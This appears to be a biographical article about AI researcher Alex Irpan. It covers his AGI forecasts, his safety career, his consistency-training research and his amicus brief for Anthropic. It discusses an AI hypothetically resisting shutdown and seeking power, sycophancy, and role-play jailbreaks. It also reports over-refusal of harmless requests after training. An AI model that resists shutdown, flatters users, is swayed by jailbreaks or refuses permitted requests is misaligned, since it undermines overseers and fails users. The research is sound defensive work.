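| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | – | – | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan admitted in 2020 that the exact years came from gut feeling, but he gave reasons for the direction of the change. One was that the dates in the 2015 forecast were absurdly spaced, with only five years between the 10% and 50% dates and twenty between 50% and 90%. He had also been surprised more often than he expected, so he spread the dates out.

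Another reason was that he had underestimated the effect of better research tools. Ten improvements of 26% multiply to a tenfold gain, and ten specialists may find those more easily than one person finds a single tenfold breakthrough. He had also expected progress to slow because people would have to label ever more training data by hand, but GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had learned from unlabelled web text. In 2015 he had credited computing power with half of the progress towards AGI, and he now raised its share to 65%.

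In *Forecasting Thread*, Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace used Irpan's 2015 and 2020 forecasts as the example when they asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum to post their own. On the related site LessWrong, commenters on *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* thought it odd to give AGI only a 10% chance of arriving in the next fifteen years and then a 40% chance in the ten after that. One argued that cheaper computing and bigger budgets should bring AGI sooner if computing power mattered as much as Irpan said. Another questioned the definition of AGI, since machines had already taken over more than 95% of the work people did two centuries ago, most of which was farming.

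His 2024 revision largely evened out his AGI forecast. His 2020 dates imply that the probability of AGI rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year until 2035, when the rate jumps to 4 points a year. His 2024 dates imply a rise of roughly 2 to 2.5 points a year until 2045.

Irpan thought AGI could come soon if larger models and more data were enough to reach it, but could take decades if researchers needed new ideas. The evidence had made the first possibility seem more likely to him, so he brought the 10% date forward. He left the 50% and 90% dates alone because the second was still plausible. He now credited computing power with 80% of progress.

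Part of that evidence was a scenario he had sketched in 2020 and judged unlikely, in which a company builds a useful product on a large language model and spends the revenue on more hardware, which makes a better model possible. ChatGPT and its competitors later set off much the same cycle. He had also expected it to be very hard to make a text predictor follow instructions, but fairly simple training on examples of instructions was enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to outperform an untuned one with 175 billion.

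He saw the supply of data as the main uncertainty. Companies had already used most of the public internet, so further growth would depend on models producing text good enough to train other models. Physical work was another obstacle, because any list covering 95% of paid work includes jobs such as cleaning and building, and very little training data comes from robots. He had co-led AutoRT partly because of that shortage.

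AI has advanced very quickly since then, especially in mathematics and software, and the 2015 forecast of a 10% chance by 2045 now looks much too cautious. The 2024 forecast is harder to judge. The date it gives for a 10% chance is little more than a year away, and AI does not yet do 95% of paid work. For work done at a computer, 2045 looks late for a 50% chance, but his definition also requires machines that can handle most physical jobs, which robots are much further from doing.

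Other writers set a lower bar than Irpan does. *My AI Opinions* uses AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs as a milestone, which leaves out most manual labour. AGI has not arrived by Irpan's economic test, but in January Willison (2026) posted a passage declaring that it already had, because language models are general and earlier systems were each built for one purpose.

Irpan does not appear to have published new dates for AGI since January 2024. In August 2026, he wrote only that AI showed no obvious signs of slowing down.

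## Why did he move to AI safety, and what has he done there?

Irpan announced the move on his blog on 6 August 2024. The month before, he had started winding down his robotics projects and joined Google DeepMind's AI safety team, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. He called his feelings about the field complicated and listed his reasons for the move in order, from the dullest to the most contentious.

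### Leaving robotics

Irpan moved partly because he wanted a change. After eight years on the robotics team, he had been there longer than his manager and the two managers before that, which he found a little unsettling. He had thought about leaving three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won MIT's puzzle hunt and had to write the next one, which took up his 2022. He was also curious whether he could succeed in a new field, and he was in a position to risk failing.

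Irpan discussed careers with someone who had decided to stay in robotics, because research rewards specialists and robotics gave him an edge over people in general machine learning. Irpan thought this was sensible, but he had argued in his previous post that other fields would start to face the kinds of problems roboticists face, so he expected some of his own experience to carry over.

He also left robotics because he had always cared more about agents, meaning systems that choose actions, than about robots. He had stayed because methods in robotics have to work on a real machine, which kept researchers from chasing success on artificial tests. By 2024, language models were starting to act as agents in software, and he was confident that software agents would work before general-purpose robots did. If he stayed, he expected to spend more and more time on the boundary between software and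 hardware, but he preferred to improve how agents reason. Language models also offered new uses for RL, which imitation learning had largely replaced in robotics. He wanted to switch early because rebuilding expertise would take time.

He wrote that creating agents that choose good actions was "just a problem I'm really interested in." He had not calculated where he could do the most good.

### His case for safety research

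Irpan begins his argument with everyday engineering, where a system often optimises something slightly different from what its makers want. Sometimes they choose a substitute because it is easier to optimise. For example, engineers want an image classifier to give as many right answers as possible, but they usually train it on a smoother score that also depends on its confidence. In other cases, the real goal is hard to write down, as with the block-stacking reward in his 2018 essay. A system can also fail on an unusual input that nobody thought to test, or because its training data fits more than one version of the task.

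People currently deal with this by looking closely at test results, trying small examples and asking how far they can trust their measurements. Irpan doubted this would work for superhuman systems, whose output is hard for people to judge, or for systems that produce millions of items a second. He also didn't trust superhuman systems to do the right thing without better supervision than people can provide today. He expected superhuman AI in his lifetime. He thought the chance that current methods would get all the way there was low, but higher than he was comfortable with.

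The claims about engineering are easy to accept, and Irpan had seen many examples himself. The argument depends more on whether AI systems will behave better as they become more capable. Irpan considered a hopeful scenario in which language models keep gaining common sense and understand what people intend, while regulators catch the rare mistakes, much as they do with medicines and workplace safety. He thought this was possible but not very likely. He was also reluctant to wait until AI had hurt many people before writing the rules.

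He also believed in instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals may seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. For example, an agent asked to book a flight can't book it if it has been shut down. Irpan thought this behavior would take a more capable model than any that existed in 2024, but he saw no reason it wouldn't happen eventually.

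He also didn't think AI had to reach AGI to transform society. He cited the writer Holden Karnofsky's argument that a company with enough computing power to train a model can also run a huge number of copies of it. Irpan thought Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies was too high, but he agreed that a large number of copies could make up for weaker ability.

### A 2% chance of catastrophe

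Irpan once worked through a list of questions to estimate what people in the field call P(doom), the probability that AI will "wreck everything". Each question assumed that the previous steps had already happened, so he could multiply the answers together. He published only the result, about 2%, but invented figures show how such a calculation works:

| Question | Invented answer | Product so far |
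|---|---|---|
| Will transformative AI exist by a given date? | 50% | 50% |
| If it exists, will it develop goals? | 40% | 20% |
| If it has goals, will it seek power? | 50% | 10% |
| If it seeks power, will it succeed? | 20% | 2% |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Someone who raised each answer by half, to 75%, 60%, 75% and 30%, would get about 10%. Irpan's steps also cover only an AI that seeks power for itself, not disasters that people might cause by misusing AI.

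Irpan said he was the kind of person who thought a 2% risk of doom was worth looking at. If doom meant the death of everyone alive, a 2% chance would amount to about 160 million deaths on average. So a person can expect AI to turn out fine and still think its risks are worth devoting a career to.

He had once hoped that companies would solve much of the problem by releasing AI products where mistakes did little damage and learning from the results. ChatGPT's release largely tested that idea. Companies made their models follow users' wishes because customers wanted that, but less safety research followed than Irpan had hoped. He thought companies in the market were good at removing obstacles to profit and quite willing to ignore hard problems that didn't stand in the way.

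### The safety community and its critics

Much of the early writing on the dangers of AGI came from two overlapping movements. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning and gather on sites such as LessWrong, while effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good. Irpan had what he called an effective altruism phase from about 2015 to 2018, when he wanted to support the movement but did not consider himself part of it. By 2024 he felt little affinity for the movement but did not hate it. He had no LessWrong account and liked to engage with the safety community in moderation. He insisted that believing safety research was important did not commit him to these groups' other beliefs.

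AI safety research had put him off in the early 2010s because it was so theoretical. He enjoyed that kind of mathematics but doubted it would matter. By 2024 there was much more experimental work, which suited his skills better. He also considered research on fairness in machine learning, but much of it dealt with classification, such as predicting who will repay a loan, and had too little to do with agents.

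Critics argue that safety research has mostly helped companies build more powerful AI. Irpan listed some of their best evidence. Researchers motivated by safety discovered the scaling laws that companies now rely on to predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Work on RLHF led to ChatGPT. A method for reading and adjusting a model's internal states became popular largely because it lowered the cost of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Some critics call all this safetywashing, or labelling work as safety when it does nothing for safety.

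Irpan replied that anyone can be accused of being insincere or confused, and that only the accused person's later actions can settle it. Most of the safety researchers he talked to seemed to him either genuine or honestly confused, and he wrote that "aiming for safety while confused is better than not aiming at all." This is a better defence of people's motives than of their results. Sincere researchers can still do more to speed up AI than to make it safe, as the history of RLHF suggests.

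### Consistency training

Irpan's best-documented safety project deals with jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as the same kind of failure. A model may correctly answer 4 when asked for 2 + 2, then answer 5 when the user says they like that number. It may refuse a dangerous request but comply when the user sets it inside a role-play. In both cases the model responds well to the plain request, which the team called the "clean" prompt, but the text added around it in the "wrapped" prompt leads the model to fail.

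Developers usually fix this by training the model on a stored set of good answers. These answers can become outdated if the company changes its rules on what the model should refuse, and they can make the model worse if they came from an older, weaker one. Consistency training avoids both problems by taking the good answers from the model itself.

The team compared two versions. One, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and others had introduced, works on the model's output. The model first answers the clean prompt. The developers then train it to give the same answer, word for word, to the wrapped prompt.

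Activation consistency training (ACT), the team's own method, works on what happens inside the model before it answers. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. ACT trains the model to produce nearly the same activations for the wrapped prompt as it originally did for the clean one:

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

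Here h is the list of activations from the model in training, and h₀ is the list from the model before training began. The double bars with the square mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. For the lists (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9), the result would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The average covers all layers, but only the text at the end that both prompts share. When the team tried to match activations at every position, training became unstable.

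An early test on a small model gave them reason to think ACT might work. When they copied the activations from the clean prompt into the model as it read the wrapped prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

Irpan and colleagues tested the methods on four of Google's openly available Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They also tested two alternatives, ordinary training on answers from older models and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one.

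For sycophancy, they used multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. BCT and ACT worked about equally well, and neither made the models less accurate on the same questions without the user's hint. BCT slightly improved that accuracy on the two largest Gemma models. Training on old answers did worse than BCT on every model, though the two tied on sycophancy for the smallest. DPO was very effective on the smallest model but came last on Gemini.

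The two methods differed much more on jailbreaks. On one set of 1,068 attempts against Gemini, BCT cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table gives averages over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 11.7% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 24.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 24.3% |

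BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Users would see a much lower rate in practice, because the team chose requests that a cautious model might misread. The team used only 191 of these requests, so the refusal rates are rough. Milder BCT settings caused fewer wrong refusals but stopped fewer jailbreaks. The team expected that adding harmless requests to the training would help, but did not try it in these experiments.

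Fresh answers mattered less here than for sycophancy. Training on old answers sometimes beat BCT, and Gemini did significantly better on one set of harmless requests when trained on its predecessor's answers. The team suggested that the predecessor was too recent for its answers to do damage, whereas the old answers in the sycophancy tests came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

The team had expected ACT either to fail or to work much better than BCT, because it acts more directly on how the model processes a prompt. They acknowledged they were wrong. The methods do seem to work differently, since BCT made the answers more alike even though it pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart.

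Consistency training can only spread good behaviour that a model already has. If the model answers a plain dangerous request, the method will teach it to answer the wrapped version too, so the team kept only examples where the model refused the plain request. People still have to write the clean prompts and choose the wrappers. A model could also learn to ignore too much of what a user writes. Some test jailbreaks were of kinds the model had seen in training, and the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the new defence.

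BCT is cheap and simple enough for a company to use, and it targets faults that companies already have commercial reasons to fix. It does little to address Irpan's larger worry about superhuman systems, because someone still has to know that the model's answer to the clean prompt is good.

### The brief in support of Anthropic

In March 2026, Irpan took a public position on a political dispute over AI. Anthropic, a rival of Google's, had supplied its model Claude to the US military. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to "all lawful use" of the model. When Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contracts and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label previously applied only to foreign companies.

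Anthropic sued on 9 March. The same day, employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief, which lets people outside a case give the court their views. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported 37 signatories, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. All signed in a personal capacity.

In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan supported both of Anthropic's limits. The US government already holds a lot of information about each citizen, but it rarely combines it all because doing so takes too much effort. AI could remove most of that effort and make it much easier to surveil anyone. Irpan was willing to accept a less efficient government to protect civil liberties. He did not want fully autonomous weapons to exist, and he thought AI was too unreliable for them anyway. The only exception he could think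 of was shooting down a missile already in flight, when a person could not react in time.

He agreed that the government could choose its contracts and might not want a supplier to restrict military operations, but he thought it should simply have cancelled the deal. He called the supply-chain label "irrational" and a serious overreach because it let the government attack an American company's business just for displeasing it. Irpan didn't enjoy political debates, and he considered the possible harm to his career, though he expected it to be small. He wrote that he generally liked to build up career capital but saw no point in it if he never spent it on things he believed in.

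Supporters of the government saw the dispute as a question of who controls the military. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war to the government (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).

The government has so far done better in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that the defence secretary had not exceeded his authority under the supply-chain law or the Constitution.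 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In its parallel case in California, Anthropic had by June asked the judge to decide without a trial, as EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) shows.

The September ruling rejects the legal case against the designation but doesn't settle whether the designation was wise. Much of Irpan's objection was that it was a bad decision that helped nobody, including the military.

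### Building AI while fearing it

By August 2026, Irpan had written that AI was still doing "increasingly concerning things" and that model misbehaviour did not feel handled. He also found it strange that some people he knew worked on making models more capable while doubting whether the technology should exist. He understood why someone would want to be in charge of a dangerous technology, but he questioned whether that reasoning applied to one of thousands of ordinary engineers or researchers.

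The question nearly applies to Irpan himself, since he works for a company that builds such models, although his job there is to make them safer. He preferred to work on the problem himself, and did not think it useful to dwell on the contradiction or spend his time persuading others to work on safety.

He also didn't want his whole life to be about AI. He recalled realising, during a conversation in San Francisco about how much language models could help bioterrorists, that he was short of oranges and needed to go to the shop. His July post was lighter, but it still began with an AI lawsuit, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's Sam Altman. After Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the case that he was not a gamer, Irpan (2026) tried to find out which technology executives play video games.
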